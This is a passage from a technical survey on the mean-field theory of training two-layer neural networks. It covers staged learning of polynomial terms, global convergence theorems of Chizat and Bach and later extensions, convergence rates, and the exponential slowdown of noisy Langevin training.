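Berthier and colleagues proposed that the higher terms appear in order of degree, with degree $k$ appearing at a time of order $\varepsilon^{1/(2k)}$ for $k\ge2$. They proved parts of this in special cases and supported the rest with heuristic calculations and simulations. When they simulated the reduced equations with ten ReLU neurons and a quadratic target, the constant, linear and quadratic terms appeared one after another, with clear plateaus at $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$. Higher degrees are hard to observe because their stages are too close together in time. At the same $\varepsilon$, the quadratic and cubic times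 are about 0.03 and 0.1, up to constants, and separating them would take a much smaller $\varepsilon$ and a prohibitively long simulation.

The proposed order can also fail. If $\varphi_k=0$, the term of degree $k$ in the risk never changes, so the network never learns that part of the target. For example, a ReLU network without thresholds can't learn a cubic term, because $\max(0,z)=\tfrac12(z+|z|)$ has no cubic term. The order also fails when the target's constant coefficient and the next few coefficients are all zero.

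In *Singular Perturbations and Hierarchical Learning in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Gerbelot and Mourrat (2026) proved that the infinitely wide network learns the constant and linear terms within the predicted times, including the factor $\tfrac14$ above. They assumed that all the coefficients $g_k$ and $\varphi_k$ are positive.

In their analysis of the quadratic stage, Berthier and colleagues had dropped the terms for components that the network had already learned, assuming that these no longer mattered. Gerbelot and Mourrat show that the dropped terms remain as large as the quadratic ones, and that they hold the averages of $a$ and $ac$ almost fixed while the network learns the quadratic component. In their simulations, the calculation without these terms diverged much too early. With the averages constrained, a small fraction of the neurons grew sharply towards the quadratic component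 while the rest adjusted to preserve the constant and linear fits.

The proof for this stage follows the neurons only until their weights reach a fixed multiple of their size at the start of the stage. It doesn't show that the network then fits the quadratic component. The results also apply to infinitely wide networks, and Gerbelot and Mourrat note that existing bounds extend such predictions to finite networks only if the width and the input dimension grow exponentially in $1/\varepsilon$.

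## When does noiseless training reach the global minimum?

The mean-field equation describes how the measure moves during training, but doesn't by itself guarantee that it reaches a global minimum. In 2018, Chizat and Bach proved that if this flow converges and the initial neurons are spread out widely enough, the limit is a global minimum. There is still no general proof that the flow converges, and the known convergence rates cover only special cases.

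### The conditions of the theorem

The theorem has two versions. The first is for neurons that are homogeneous of degree two, which means that multiplying all of a neuron's parameters by $c>0$ multiplies its output by $c^2$. A ReLU neuron has this property, with one factor of $c$ from the output weight and one from the hidden weights and threshold. The theorem requires the following:

- The loss is convex in the output, and any penalty is also homogeneous of degree two, as weight decay is.
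- The initial support is bounded and separates small parameters from large ones. More precisely, there are two spheres around the origin such that every continuous path from the inner to the outer one crosses the support. A uniform distribution on a sphere satisfies this, but a finite set of neurons doesn't if each neuron has two or more parameters.
- The potential $\Psi$, restricted to the unit sphere, has enough regular values. These are levels at which its slope is nowhere zero. Smooth enough functions always have them, and the known counterexamples are artificial.
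- The flow converges in $W_2$ to some measure.

Under these conditions, the limit has the lowest loss of any measure. The theorem also covers finite networks whose initial neurons approach the same distribution as the width grows. Their loss approaches the minimum as width and training time go to infinity, in either order.

The second version is for bounded activations such as the sigmoid, where the neuron is homogeneous (of degree one) only in its output weight. The support of the initial measure must then separate large negative output weights from large positive ones. The simplest way to do this is to start every output weight at zero and spread the hidden weights over their whole space.

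The ReLU itself needs to be modified because its derivative with respect to the hidden weights jumps where those weights are all zero, so the gradient flow is not well defined there. Chizat and Bach replace each hidden weight $w$ with its signed square $w|w|$ and fix the output weight at $+1$ or $-1$. The modified network can represent the same functions, but gradient descent takes a different path through them. For this network, they assumed the condition on regular values because they could not verify it.

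### The toy problem with both signs

Training on the toy problem gets stuck if every weight starts small and positive. In one dimension a sphere is a pair of points $\pm r$, so the separation condition requires neurons on both sides of zero. When this condition holds, training reaches the global minimum, although slowly if one sign is rare. The theorem assumes at least two parameters per neuron, but the mechanism is the same.

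With the signed square, a neuron outputs $w^2$ on the input that matches its sign. The network's output $m_-$ on the input $-1$ is then the average of $w^2$ over all neurons, counting only those with negative weights. Each of these weights moves outwards at speed $2|w|(1-m_-)$, so

$$\frac{dm_-}{dt}=4\,m_-(1-m_-).$$

This is the logistic equation. Its solution grows exponentially at first, provided $m_-$ is not exactly zero. Suppose 1% of the weights start at $-1$ and the rest at $+1$. The error on the input $-1$ then falls from 0.99 to 0.5 in a time of about 1.15, because the few neurons at $-1$ grow in proportion to their size. With the original neurons, the error shrinks like $e^{-0.01t}$ and the same drop takes a time of 68.

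### Why a bad limit is impossible

The general proof uses the same growth. Write a neuron's parameters as a length $r$ times a direction $\omega$ on the unit sphere. By homogeneity, $\Psi(r\omega)=r^2\,\Psi(\omega)$, and moving against the gradient of $\Psi$ gives

$$\frac{dr}{dt}=-2r\,\Psi(\omega),\qquad \frac{d\omega}{dt}=-\nabla\Psi(\omega),$$

where $\nabla$ is the slope along the sphere. At a stationary measure, every neuron of nonzero length must therefore have $\Psi=0$. If $\Psi$ is also non-negative in all other directions, the measure is a global minimum. A bad stationary measure must leave some direction with negative potential, and there can be no neurons in that direction.

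Suppose the flow converges to such a measure. Choose a regular value $-\eta<0$ of its potential $\Psi$, and let $K$ be the set of directions where $\Psi\le-\eta$. On the boundary of $K$, the slope of $\Psi$ is nonzero and neurons move downhill, so they cannot leave $K$. Inside $K$, their lengths grow at a relative rate of at least $2\eta$. Both facts remain true, with slightly smaller constants, for every measure close enough to the limit. If some neurons are in $K$ once the flow is that close, the mean squared length of the neurons in $K$ grows exponentially, which eventually forces the measure away from the limit and contradicts convergence.

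The separation condition guarantees that every ray from the origin meets the support of the neuron distribution at any finite time, because the flow moves neurons continuously and cannot open a hole in the support. Chizat and Bach prove this with topological degree theory, which counts the solutions of an equation in a way that continuous changes cannot alter. The property can fail in the limit of infinite time, since the final measure may consist of a few atoms, but the argument needs it only at a finite time.

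Chizat (2020), in *Sparse Optimization on Measures with Over-parameterized Gradient Descent*, writes the flow in a form that shows what homogeneity contributes. Let $\nu$ be the measure on directions that counts each neuron with weight $r^2$. This measure determines the network's output, and it follows

$$\partial_t\nu=\nabla\cdot(\nu\,\nabla\Psi)-4\,\Psi\,\nu .$$

The first term moves mass continuously, as before. The second adds mass where $\Psi$ is negative and removes it where $\Psi$ is positive. Gradient descent still can't carry neurons across a gap, but a few neurons already in a good direction can grow until they contribute substantially to the network's output.

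Without this growth, a spread-out initialization doesn't guarantee that training reaches the global minimum. Neurons that descend a fixed function independently, as in the earlier example, can still end in its local minima.

### How many neurons the experiments needed

The theorem doesn't specify how wide the network must be, so Chizat and Bach tested small problems. In one, a ReLU "teacher" with four neurons produced the targets, and the trained network's weights started on a small sphere. Training failed to reach the global minimum with 5 neurons but reached it with 10 and with 100.

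A second test was sparse deconvolution, which means recovering a few spikes from a blurred and noisy signal. It has the same structure as a two-layer network, with a spike's height as the output weight and its position as the hidden weight. For five spikes on a circle, training started from evenly spaced positions and heights of zero. It failed with 6 particles and succeeded with 10 and with 100.

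The initial heights also mattered. When all particles started at height 1, training failed with 15 particles and succeeded with 30. When half started at $+1$ and half at $-1$, 10 were enough. All of these starts satisfy the theorem's condition in the infinite limit. But if every height starts positive and the solution needs a negative spike, a particle's height must first shrink to zero before the particle slides out of the region where it is needed. This happens only for particles very close to a ridge of the potential, so the starting grid has to be finer.

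In 100 dimensions, with teachers of 20 neurons, Chizat and Bach found that networks only slightly wider than the teacher usually reached the minimum, up to the accuracy of the optimisation. The theorem can't explain success at such small widths, because covering a sphere in 100 dimensions takes exponentially many neurons. But the growth argument still applies at finite width. Training leaves the neighbourhood of a bad stationary point if at least one neuron is in the region $K$ when training arrives there. The question is then how large these regions are in a given problem, which Chizat and Bach leave open.

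### Smooth activations and several outputs

Many modern networks use GELU or SiLU activations, smooth functions that resemble the ReLU for large inputs but are not homogeneous. Petit and colleagues extend the theorem to these activations, and to networks with several outputs, using only the fact that a neuron's contribution is linear in its output weights.

Let $a$ be a neuron's output weights (a vector if there are several outputs) and $v$ its hidden weights and threshold. The potential has the form $\Psi(a,v)=a\cdot g(v)$, so $a$ changes at rate $-g(v)$ and

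$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\frac{|a|^2}{2}=-a\cdot g(v)=-\Psi(a,v).$$

The output weights therefore grow as long as the potential at the neuron's position is negative. Petit and colleagues define an escape region for a measure $\rho$ as a set of parameters with nonempty interior where this growth continues indefinitely. If a neuron starts in the region and the network's measure stays close to $\rho$, the potential at the neuron's position stays below some fixed $-\eta$.

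Suppose that the flow converges to $\rho$, and let $t_0$ be a time after which it stays close to $\rho$. If the initial distribution covers the whole parameter space, the distribution at $t_0$ does too, so a positive fraction $q$ of the neurons is in the escape region at that time. The mean of $|a|^2$ is then at least $2\eta q(t-t_0)$, which grows without bound. But convergence in $W_2$ would keep this mean bounded, so $\rho$ can't be the limit.

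What remains is to find an escape region for every measure that is not a minimum. The difficulty is to keep a neuron inside the region while its weights grow. Petit and colleagues give three constructions:

| Where the escape region lies | Activations | Outputs | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large output weight, hidden weights where $g$ has the opposite sign | sigmoid, tanh, softsign | one | continuous density |
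| Large output weights, hidden weights near a peak of $\lvert g\rvert^2$ | sigmoid, tanh, GELU, SiLU, Mish, softplus | any number | finite datasets allowed |
| Output and hidden weights both large | GELU, SiLU, Mish, ELU, softplus | any number | a density |

The first construction also corrects a step in the 2018 proof. The output of a sigmoid neuron hardly changes once its hidden weights are very large, so the slope of $g$ shrinks with distance from the origin. A small change in the measure could then reverse the slope at the boundary of the region and let neurons leave. Petit and colleagues add a condition that limits the change in slope relative to the distance, and show that it holds for the activations in the first row if the density of the inputs decays fast enough.

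With several outputs, $a$ can rotate while the hidden weights move, and a neuron may turn away from the direction in which it was useful. The second construction prevents this by keeping $v$ near a peak of $|g|^2$. If the peak is non-degenerate (|g|^2 curves downwards in every direction there), training moves the hidden weights back towards it as $a$ turns. The third construction relies on a GELU neuron with very large weights behaving almost like a ReLU neuron, so the homogeneous argument nearly applies.

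Each construction needs an assumption that is hard to check in advance. For every measure that is not a minimum, the first and third need a regular value, and the second needs a non-degenerate peak. All three also require a loss without a penalty and an activation with a continuous derivative, which excludes the ReLU. Only the second construction covers bounded activations with several outputs, and Petit and colleagues call a better understanding of this case a major open question.

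They also prove that the flow exists and is unique for Gaussian initial weights, which practitioners often use. The 2018 theorem required the initial weights, or at least the output weights, to be bounded.

### The assumption that training converges

Both theorems assume that the flow has a limit in $W_2$. This can fail in two ways.

First, a minimiser may not exist, as Wojtowytsch noted for the expected loss, and networks can then approach the infimum of the loss only with ever larger weights. The same happens with the logistic loss on data that the network can separate perfectly, because scaling up a correct classifier always lowers the loss. In both cases, the theorems imply that the flow does not converge, but they don't determine whether the loss approaches its infimum. A penalty on the weights removes this problem, but only the 2018 theorem allows one.

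Second, the flow could stay bounded without ever converging. Gradient flows can do this even in finite dimensions, although Chizat and Bach regard such cases as exceptional. The standard way to exclude them is a Łojasiewicz inequality, which bounds the gap between the loss and its optimal value by a power of the slope, and so limits how flat the loss can be near a stationary point. Chizat and Bach knew of no general Łojasiewicz inequality for losses that are not displacement convex. They did weaken the convergence assumption somewhat in the homogeneous case, where it is enough that the measure $\nu$ on directions converges weakly, meaning that averages of continuous functions converge. Petit and colleagues mention a more recent abstract principle that gives conditions for a Wasserstein gradient flow to approach the set of stationary measures, but its application to neural networks remains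 open.

Even if the flow converges, the proofs don't bound the time it takes. Near a bad stationary measure, homogeneous neurons with a total squared length of $\delta$ in the region $K$ need a time of order $\log(1/\delta)/\eta$ to grow large enough to matter. Because the dependence on $\delta$ is logarithmic, a small $\delta$ adds fairly little delay at infinite width, but $\eta$ can be arbitrarily small, and the flow may pass near many such measures.

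### Rates when the solution is sparse

Chizat derives an explicit convergence rate for problems with a penalty on total mass and a single minimiser that consists of finitely many atoms. He also assumes that the minimiser is non-degenerate. This requires, among other things, that its potential (including the penalty) be strictly positive away from the atoms and curve upwards in every direction at each atom.

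He then proves that there is a threshold above the minimum loss below which the squared slope of the loss is at least a constant times the remaining gap. The gap therefore shrinks exponentially:

$$J(\nu_t)-J_*\le\bigl(J(\nu_0)-J_*\bigr)\,e^{-ct},$$

where $J$ is the loss with the penalty, $J_*$ is its minimum and $c>0$ depends on the problem. This holds for any measure below the threshold, whether it has ten atoms or a smooth density. The loss is still not convex along the flow's paths, and bad stationary points remain above the threshold.

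The penalty is essential to this result when output weights can have either sign. Near the minimum, the neurons form a cluster around each atom. The errors on the data control the total mass and average position of each cluster, but only the curvature of the potential pulls the neurons within a cluster together. For a small penalty of strength $\lambda$, this curvature is proportional to $\lambda$, and so is the rate. Without a penalty, the potential is zero everywhere at the optimum, so the exponential rate is lost.

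With finitely many training examples, training can converge exponentially fast without a penalty if the kernel $K_t$ from the previous section stays positive definite. In the toy problem, the smallest eigenvalue of $K_t$ is the fraction of neurons with the rarer sign. Petit and colleagues cite Chen, Vanden-Eijnden and Bruna, who proved that the training loss converges exponentially for wide two-layer networks with fixed output weights and linearly independent inputs.

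Getting below Chizat's threshold from an arbitrary start is harder. He proves that training succeeds if the initial particles cover the space of directions densely and change mass much faster than they move. Training then first reweights nearly fixed particles, which is almost a convex problem, and later moves them into place. The number of particles needed for a dense enough cover grows exponentially with the dimension. For a ReLU-type network, ordinary gradient descent fixes the ratio of movement speed to mass-change speed at one, so the theorem doesn't cover it if the required ratio is smaller. In Chizat's experiments, the restriction on speeds seemed unnecessary.

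Chizat tried to remove the restriction but could only prove that the gap falls like $1/\sqrt{\eta t}$ as long as the density of $\nu$ stays above $\eta$ wherever the potential has been negative. The density may fall too quickly for this to give a rate, and the flow can then stay near a saddle for an unbounded time. He adds that his global bounds are "not useful" for neural networks because it is unclear how to verify non-degeneracy in advance.

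Some problems have a minimising measure that is smooth instead of concentrated on atoms. *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks* (Glasgow and Bruna, 2026) reports that other researchers obtained convergence rates for mean-field ReLU networks in this case. If the minimising measure is smooth enough and training starts close to it, the time needed to reach a loss of $\epsilon$ is polynomial in $1/\epsilon$. This result is also local, so it doesn't cover how long training takes to get close.

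### A global rate for linear networks

The answer is completely known for two-layer networks without an activation function. Zhang and Peyré (2026), in *Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training*, study neurons that map an input $z$ to $v\,(u\cdot z)$, where $u$ holds the incoming weights and $v$ the outgoing ones. The network can represent only linear functions, but the loss is not convex in the weights.

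The case of one input and one output shows how the proof works. Let $P$, $Q$ and $R$ be the averages of $u^2$, $v^2$ and $uv$ over the neurons. The network multiplies its input by $R$, and we take the loss to be $\tfrac12(R-\beta)^2$ for a target slope $\beta$. Gradient descent moves $u$ at speed $-(R-\beta)v$ and $v$ at speed $-(R-\beta)u$, which gives

$$\frac{dR}{dt}=-(P+Q)(R-\beta).$$

Training could stall only if $P+Q$ approached zero. Differentiating shows that $P-Q$ and $PQ-R^2$ stay constant during training. Since $(P+Q)^2=(P-Q)^2+4(PQ-R^2)+4R^2$, the sum $P+Q$ can't fall below a bound set by the initial weights. If $u$ and $v$ are initially independent, each with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, that bound is $2\sigma^2$. The error then shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-2\sigma^2t}$, and the loss at least as fast as $e^{-4\sigma^2t}$.

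In higher dimensions, the matrix of second moments of the weights replaces these three averages, and conserved quantities again keep it from degenerating. Zhang and Peyré prove that the excess loss shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-4\sigma^2\kappa t}$ from any such start. The constant $\kappa$ depends on how steeply the loss, as a function of the network's overall linear map, rises away from its minimum. The proof doesn't assume that the flow converges. With high probability, nearly the same rate holds for finite networks whose width is proportional to the sum of the input and output dimensions.

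The initial weights still have to be rich enough. Zhang and Peyré give an example with two inputs and two outputs in which every neuron uses only the first input and the first output, while the target connects the second input to the second output. All the gradients are zero, so the network never learns, much like in the toy problem with only positive weights.

The proof works because the second moments of the weights determine their own evolution. With a nonlinear activation this is no longer true in general, because the gradients depend on the full distribution of the weights.

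### Targets that take exponentially long to learn

For some targets, no choice of width or initial distribution makes training fast. Na and Yang (2026), in *Curse of Dimensionality in Neural Network Optimization*, consider inputs distributed uniformly on the cube $[0,1]^d$ and targets with $r$ continuous derivatives, where $r<d/2$. They prove that for some such target, the risk cannot stay below any multiple of $t^{-\gamma}$ if

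$$\gamma>\frac{4r}{d-2r}.$$

The bound applies to gradient flow on the risk or the training loss, at any finite or infinite width and with any number of examples. The activation must be Lipschitz (have bounded slope), and the initial weights must have a finite second moment. Na and Yang extend an earlier bound for Lipschitz targets. That bound has exponent $4/(d-2)$, the same as theirs for $r=1$.

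The proof combines a limit on how fast weights can grow with a limit on what small weights can represent. The loss falls at a rate equal to the mean squared speed of the neurons. Since the total fall is at most the initial loss $L_0$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$W_2(\rho_0,\rho_t)\le\sqrt{t\,L_0}.$$

The mean squared size of the weights therefore grows at most in proportion to $t$, and so does the network's Barron norm, up to constants. Na and Yang then show that for some targets with $r$ derivatives, functions of Barron norm at most $\kappa$ generally cannot achieve a root-mean-square error below about $\kappa^{-2r/(d-2r)}$. Squaring this and setting $\kappa$ proportional to $t$ gives the exponent in the bound.

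With 100 inputs and one derivative, the exponent is about 0.04. If the risk followed this power law, halving it would multiply the training time by about 24 million. With ten derivatives, the exponent is $\tfrac12$ and the factor would be four. Smoothness helps, but the number of derivatives has to grow with the input dimension to keep the training time reasonable.

These hard targets lie outside Barron space, so no measure with finite second moment represents them. If the flow converged in $W_2$, its limit would have positive risk. Training can therefore bring the risk to zero only if the flow does not converge, so neither global convergence theorem covers these targets. The lower bound does not apply to targets inside Barron space, because a network with a fixed, finite norm can represent them. Neither Chizat and Bach nor Petit and colleagues give an upper bound on the training time for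 those targets.

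## What does adding noise to training guarantee?

When every neuron in the toy problem starts on the positive side, training gets stuck because the gradient never carries a neuron across zero, but random noise can. Mean-field Langevin dynamics is the infinite-width limit of gradient descent with a small Gaussian displacement added to every neuron at every step. For suitable neurons, it converges exponentially fast to a unique global minimum. However, the noise changes the objective, and the guaranteed convergence rate becomes exponentially small as the noise decreases.

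### Noise acts as an entropy penalty

With step size $\eta$, the noisy update is

$$\theta_i\leftarrow\theta_i-\eta\,\nabla_\theta\Psi(\theta_i;\rho_N)+\sqrt{2\lambda\eta}\;\xi_i,$$

where each $\xi_i$ is a fresh standard Gaussian vector and $\lambda$ is the noise level, or temperature. In this section $\Psi$ includes weight decay of strength $\lambda'$:

$$\Psi(\theta;\rho)=\sum_j\bigl(f(x_j;\rho)-y_j\bigr)\,\sigma(x_j;\theta)+\lambda'|\theta|^2 .$$

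Small steps average out the noise of stochastic gradient descent, but they don't average out this noise. A time $\delta$ contains $\delta/\eta$ steps, each of which adds a variance of $2\lambda\eta$ to every parameter, so the total is $2\lambda\delta$ for any step size. For a smooth function $\chi$ of a neuron's parameters, a second-order Taylor expansion shows that the noise changes the average of $\chi$ by $\lambda\eta$ times the average of $\Delta\chi$, the sum of its second derivatives. The mean-field equation therefore gains a diffusion term:

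$$\partial_t\rho_t=\nabla\cdot(\rho_t\nabla_\theta\Psi)+\lambda\Delta\rho_t=\nabla\cdot\bigl(\rho_t\nabla_\theta(\Psi+\lambda\log\rho_t)\bigr).$$

The second form holds because $\Delta\rho=\nabla\cdot(\rho\,\nabla\log\rho)$. It is the Wasserstein gradient flow of

$$F(\rho)=L(\rho)+\lambda'\int|\theta|^2\,\rho(d\theta)+\lambda\int\rho\log\rho\,d\theta .$$

The last integral is the negative of the entropy. It penalises concentrated measures and is infinite for atoms.

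The first two terms of $F$ are convex along mixtures and the entropy term is strictly convex, so $F$ has at most one minimiser. At the minimiser $\rho_*$, the sum $\Psi+\lambda\log\rho_*$ is constant, which gives

$$\rho_*(\theta)=\frac1Z\exp\Bigl(-\frac{\Psi(\theta;\rho_*)}{\lambda}\Bigr),$$

with $Z$ chosen so that the total mass is 1. Physicists call this form a Gibbs distribution. The equation is self-consistent: $\rho_*$ determines the potential, which in turn determines $\rho_*$. Weight decay is necessary for bounded neurons, because otherwise the exponential would not decay at infinity and no $Z$ would exist.

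Noiseless training can stop when the slope of $\Psi$ is zero wherever there are neurons. Adding noise immediately spreads some mass over the whole parameter space, so the corresponding condition for noisy training has to hold everywhere, and only $\rho_*$ satisfies it.

In the toy problem, take $\lambda'=0.05$ and start with all weights positive. At low noise the neurons first settle near $w=0.91$. To reach zero from there, a neuron has to climb a barrier of height 0.041 in $\Psi$, and beyond zero the potential falls steeply. The typical time to climb a barrier of height $h$ grows like $e^{h/\lambda}$. This factor is about 60 for $\lambda=0.01$, but about $10^{18}$ for $\lambda=0.001$. Reflecting all the weights leaves $F$ unchanged, so its unique minimiser is symmetric. For $\lambda=0.01$ it consists of two clusters around $\pm1.67$ with standard deviation 0.32, and the network outputs 0.83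 on both examples. (Weight decay accounts for nearly all of the difference from 1.)

In 2018, Mei and colleagues proved that the noisy flow converges to the minimiser of $F$ for bounded, smooth neurons. The number of steps doesn't depend on the width, but they gave no explicit rate.

### The proof of exponential convergence

Two papers from 2022 independently supply the rate, with the same short proof: *Convex Analysis of the Mean Field Langevin Dynamics* by Nitanda, Wu and Suzuki and *Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* by Chizat. Write $q$ for the current density of neurons. The proximal Gibbs distribution of $q$ is

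$$p_q(\theta)=\frac{1}{Z(q)}\exp\Bigl(-\frac{\Psi(\theta;q)}{\lambda}\Bigr).$$

The neurons would settle into this distribution if the potential stayed as it is now. At the optimum $q_*$, the two distributions coincide. The proof measures their difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)=\int q\log(q/p)\,d\theta$, which is zero only if $q=p$.

1. **The divergence bounds the optimality gap.** By linear convexity, the loss with weight decay at any density $\nu$ is at least its value at $q$ plus $\int\Psi(\theta;q)(\nu-q)\,d\theta$. Adding the entropy terms and using $\Psi=-\lambda\log p_q-\lambda\log Z(q)$ gives
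$$F(q)-F(\nu)\le\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q\|p_q)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\|p_q).$$
The last term is never positive, so with $\nu=q_*$ we get $F(q)-F(q_*)\le\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q\|p_q)$.

2. **The slope measures the same difference.** Each neuron's effective velocity is $-\nabla(\Psi+\lambda\log q)=-\lambda\nabla\log(q/p_q)$, so
$$\frac{dF}{dt}=-\lambda^2\int\Bigl|\nabla\log\frac{q}{p_q}\Bigr|^2q\,d\theta .$$

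3. **A log-Sobolev inequality connects the two.** A distribution $p$ satisfies this inequality with constant $\alpha>0$ if, for every $q$,
$$\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)\le\frac1{2\alpha}\int\Bigl|\nabla\log\frac qp\Bigr|^2q\,d\theta .$$
If every $p_q$ satisfies it with the same $\alpha$, then $F$ falls at a rate of at least $2\alpha\lambda^2\,\mathrm{KL}(q\|p_q)$, which is at least $2\alpha\lambda\,(F(q)-F(q_*))$.

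Therefore

$$F(q_t)-F(q_*)\le e^{-2\alpha\lambda t}\,\bigl(F(q_0)-F(q_*)\bigr).$$

The gap is also at least $\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q\|q_*)$, so the distribution of neurons converges along with the objective. Chizat calls this pair of bounds the "entropy sandwich".

Noiseless training fails when the slope becomes small far from the optimum, and the log-Sobolev inequality rules this out. But its constant $\alpha$ can be tiny. Suppose $p$ has two equal, well-separated peaks and $q$ covers only one of them. The divergence is then about $\log2$, but $q/p$ is constant except between the peaks, where $q$ has almost no mass. The integral on the right is therefore tiny, so $\alpha$ must be too.

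### A computable optimality gap

The quantity $\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q\|p_q)$ is also a duality gap. For the squared loss, the dual problem is to choose one number $g_j$ per training example so as to maximise

$$D(g)=-\sum_j\Bigl(\frac{g_j^2}{2}+g_jy_j\Bigr)-\lambda\log\int\exp\Bigl(-\frac1\lambda\Bigl(\sum_jg_j\,\sigma(x_j;\theta)+\lambda'|\theta|^2\Bigr)\Bigr)d\theta .$$

No value of $D$ exceeds any value of $F$. If we set each $g_j$ to the current error $f(x_j)-y_j$, the exponential is proportional to $p_q$, and $F(q)-D(g)$ equals $\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q\|p_q)$. The training errors alone therefore determine $p_q$, and we can bound how far $F(q)$ is above its minimum without knowing that minimum.

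This is a smoothed version of the earlier test for global optimality, which compared the average of $\Psi$ with its lowest value. The expression $-\lambda\log\int e^{-\Psi/\lambda}d\theta$ replaces the lowest value, so neurons far from the minimum of $\Psi$ also contribute slightly.

Nitanda and colleagues measured the duality gap on 1,000 examples with five inputs each. They trained 1,000 tanh neurons with $\lambda=\lambda'=0.01$ and estimated the entropy from distances between neighbouring neurons. By the end of training, the primal and dual values were close.

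### How the guaranteed time grows as noise falls

To bound $\alpha$, start with weight decay alone. The Gibbs distribution is then a Gaussian with log-Sobolev constant $2\lambda'/\lambda$. The data change $\Psi$ by at most some $B$ in either direction if the neurons and the loss gradient are bounded. By a standard result of Holley and Stroock, a change of this size reduces the constant by at most a factor of $e^{2B/\lambda}$, so

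$$\alpha\ge\frac{2\lambda'}{\lambda}\,e^{-2B/\lambda}.$$

The guaranteed decay rate $2\alpha\lambda$ is then $4\lambda'e^{-2B/\lambda}$. With $B=1$ and $\lambda'=0.01$, the gap shrinks by a factor of $e$ in at most the following time:

| Noise level $\lambda$ | Guaranteed time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 185 |
| 0.5 | 1,400 |
| 0.2 | 550,000 |
| 0.1 | $1.2\times10^{10}$ |
| 0.05 | $5.9\times10^{18}$ |

Halving $\lambda$ squares the exponential factor. Discrete steps double the exponent, because Nitanda and colleagues' bound on the number of steps grows like $1/(\alpha\lambda)^2$.

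We can't use a large $\lambda$, because the entropy penalty would move the minimiser too far from the one we want. Chizat bounds the resulting increase in the optimal value by order $\lambda\log(1/\lambda)$. An excess loss of $\epsilon$ therefore requires $\lambda$ somewhat below $\epsilon$, which makes the guaranteed time exponential in $1/\epsilon$, up to logarithms in the exponent.

No proof can remove this slowdown from the bound for all convex objectives. In the earlier example of neurons that descend a fixed function independently, each neuron has to cross the function's barriers by itself. Particular networks may still train much faster than the bound. The experiment just described used $\lambda=0.01$, for which the formula with $B=1$ gives a time of about $10^{88}$.

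*Local convergence of mean-field Langevin dynamics* (Wang and Chizat, February 2026) proves a faster rate for training that starts near the optimum by replacing the log-Sobolev inequality with the weaker Poincaré inequality. At low temperature, the Poincaré constant is typically larger than the log-Sobolev constant by a factor of about $1/\lambda$. This improves the rate, but an exponential dependence remains wherever there are barriers.

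The bound on $\alpha$ also assumes bounded, smooth neurons, which again excludes unbounded output weights and the ReLU. Zhang, Huang and Yu (2022), in *Mean-Field Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, object that a network with fixed output weights is not a real two-layer network. They allow unbounded output weights by using a penalty that grows fast enough for large weights, and prove exponential convergence for activations such as the sigmoid and a smoothed ReLU. Their theorem still requires a loss with bounded slope, so it doesn't cover the squared loss.

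### Reducing the noise during training

Annealing starts with high noise, which lets neurons cross barriers, and then reduces it to remove the entropy penalty. Chizat studies the schedule $\lambda_t=c/\log t$. Suppose the log-Sobolev constant at noise level $\lambda$ is at least of order $e^{-c_*/\lambda}$. At time $t$ it is then at least of order $t^{-c_*/c}$. If $c>c_*$, this falls slowly enough for the neurons to keep up with the moving minimiser, and the loss with weight decay approaches its true minimum at a rate of

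$$\frac{\log\log t}{\log t}.$$

Ignoring constants, this falls below 0.1 only when $t$ reaches about $3.5\times10^{15}$. Faster cooling can fail even for independent neurons. The chance per unit time of escaping a local minimum behaves like $t^{-c_*/c}$. If $c<c_*$, the sum of these chances over all time is finite, so a neuron may never escape.

Chizat's experiments used much faster cooling, with noise proportional to $1/t$ for 800 steps and none after that. He fitted 50 particles to a target of ten atoms on a two-dimensional torus. Over ten runs, annealing consistently gave a lower final loss than noiseless descent, which got stuck in worse local minima.

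For classification, Suzuki, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Feature learning via mean-field Langevin dynamics*, halve $\lambda$ after each round of training. With the logistic loss, the slope on each example is never larger than the loss. The data's contribution $B$ to the potential therefore shrinks with the training loss, which is at most a constant times $\lambda$ after each round. The ratio $B/\lambda$ stays bounded, and the exponential dependence on $1/\lambda$ disappears. This works if some distribution fits the data closely and has a bounded divergence from a fixed Gaussian. The bound on that divergence still appears in the exponent, so a complicated target can still require an exponential amount of computation.

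### Few examples, but exponential computation

Suzuki and colleagues apply their theory to sparse parities. Each of the $d$ inputs is positive or negative with equal probability, and the label is the sign of the product of $k$ of them. Kernel methods need about $d^k$ examples because they can't adapt to the unknown set of relevant inputs. Noisy mean-field training needs only about $d$, with a classification error of order $d/n$ for $n$ examples. For $d=100$ and $k=4$, kernel methods need about $10^8$ examples and noisy mean-field training needs about 100, up to constants and logarithms.

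However, the proof requires a width and a number of steps that are exponential in $d$. Suzuki and colleagues compare this with an earlier analysis of two-phase stochastic gradient descent, which needs only a constant width and a number of steps proportional to $d$. The error bound in that earlier analysis is $d^{(k+1)/2}/\sqrt n$, so it needs about $d^{k+1}$ examples.

Structure in the inputs can reduce both the number of examples and the width required. *How Structured Data Guides Feature Learning*, by Nitanda et al., shows that this happens when the input coordinates have different magnitudes and the large ones determine the parity.

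Mousavi-Hosseini, Wu and Erdogdu (2024), in *Learning Multi-Index Models with Neural Networks via Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, extend the sample bound to targets of the form $g(u_1\cdot x,\dots,u_k\cdot x)$, where $g$ and the directions $u_i$ are unknown. Earlier guarantees for gradient methods required a number of examples that grew as a power of $d$, with an exponent that depended on $g$. The new bound is almost linear in an effective dimension, which can be much smaller than $d$ if the inputs vary mainly in a few directions. The computation can still be exponential in the effective dimension.

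Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues also look for cases that take only polynomial time, by confining the hidden weights to a curved compact space such as a sphere. The curvature of a high-dimensional sphere gives the uniform distribution a log-Sobolev constant proportional to the dimension. A sufficiently smooth potential preserves most of that constant, avoiding the exponential loss in the Holley–Stroock bound. This approach limits how low the noise can be, and they need further assumptions on the problem to show that the network also learns the target.

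Noise may help with learning as well as with optimisation. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) reports sparse-parity experiments in which a moderate noise level lowered the number of examples at which finite networks began to learn. (The "mean field" of its title is a different approximation from the one here.)

### Finite networks without a log-Sobolev inequality

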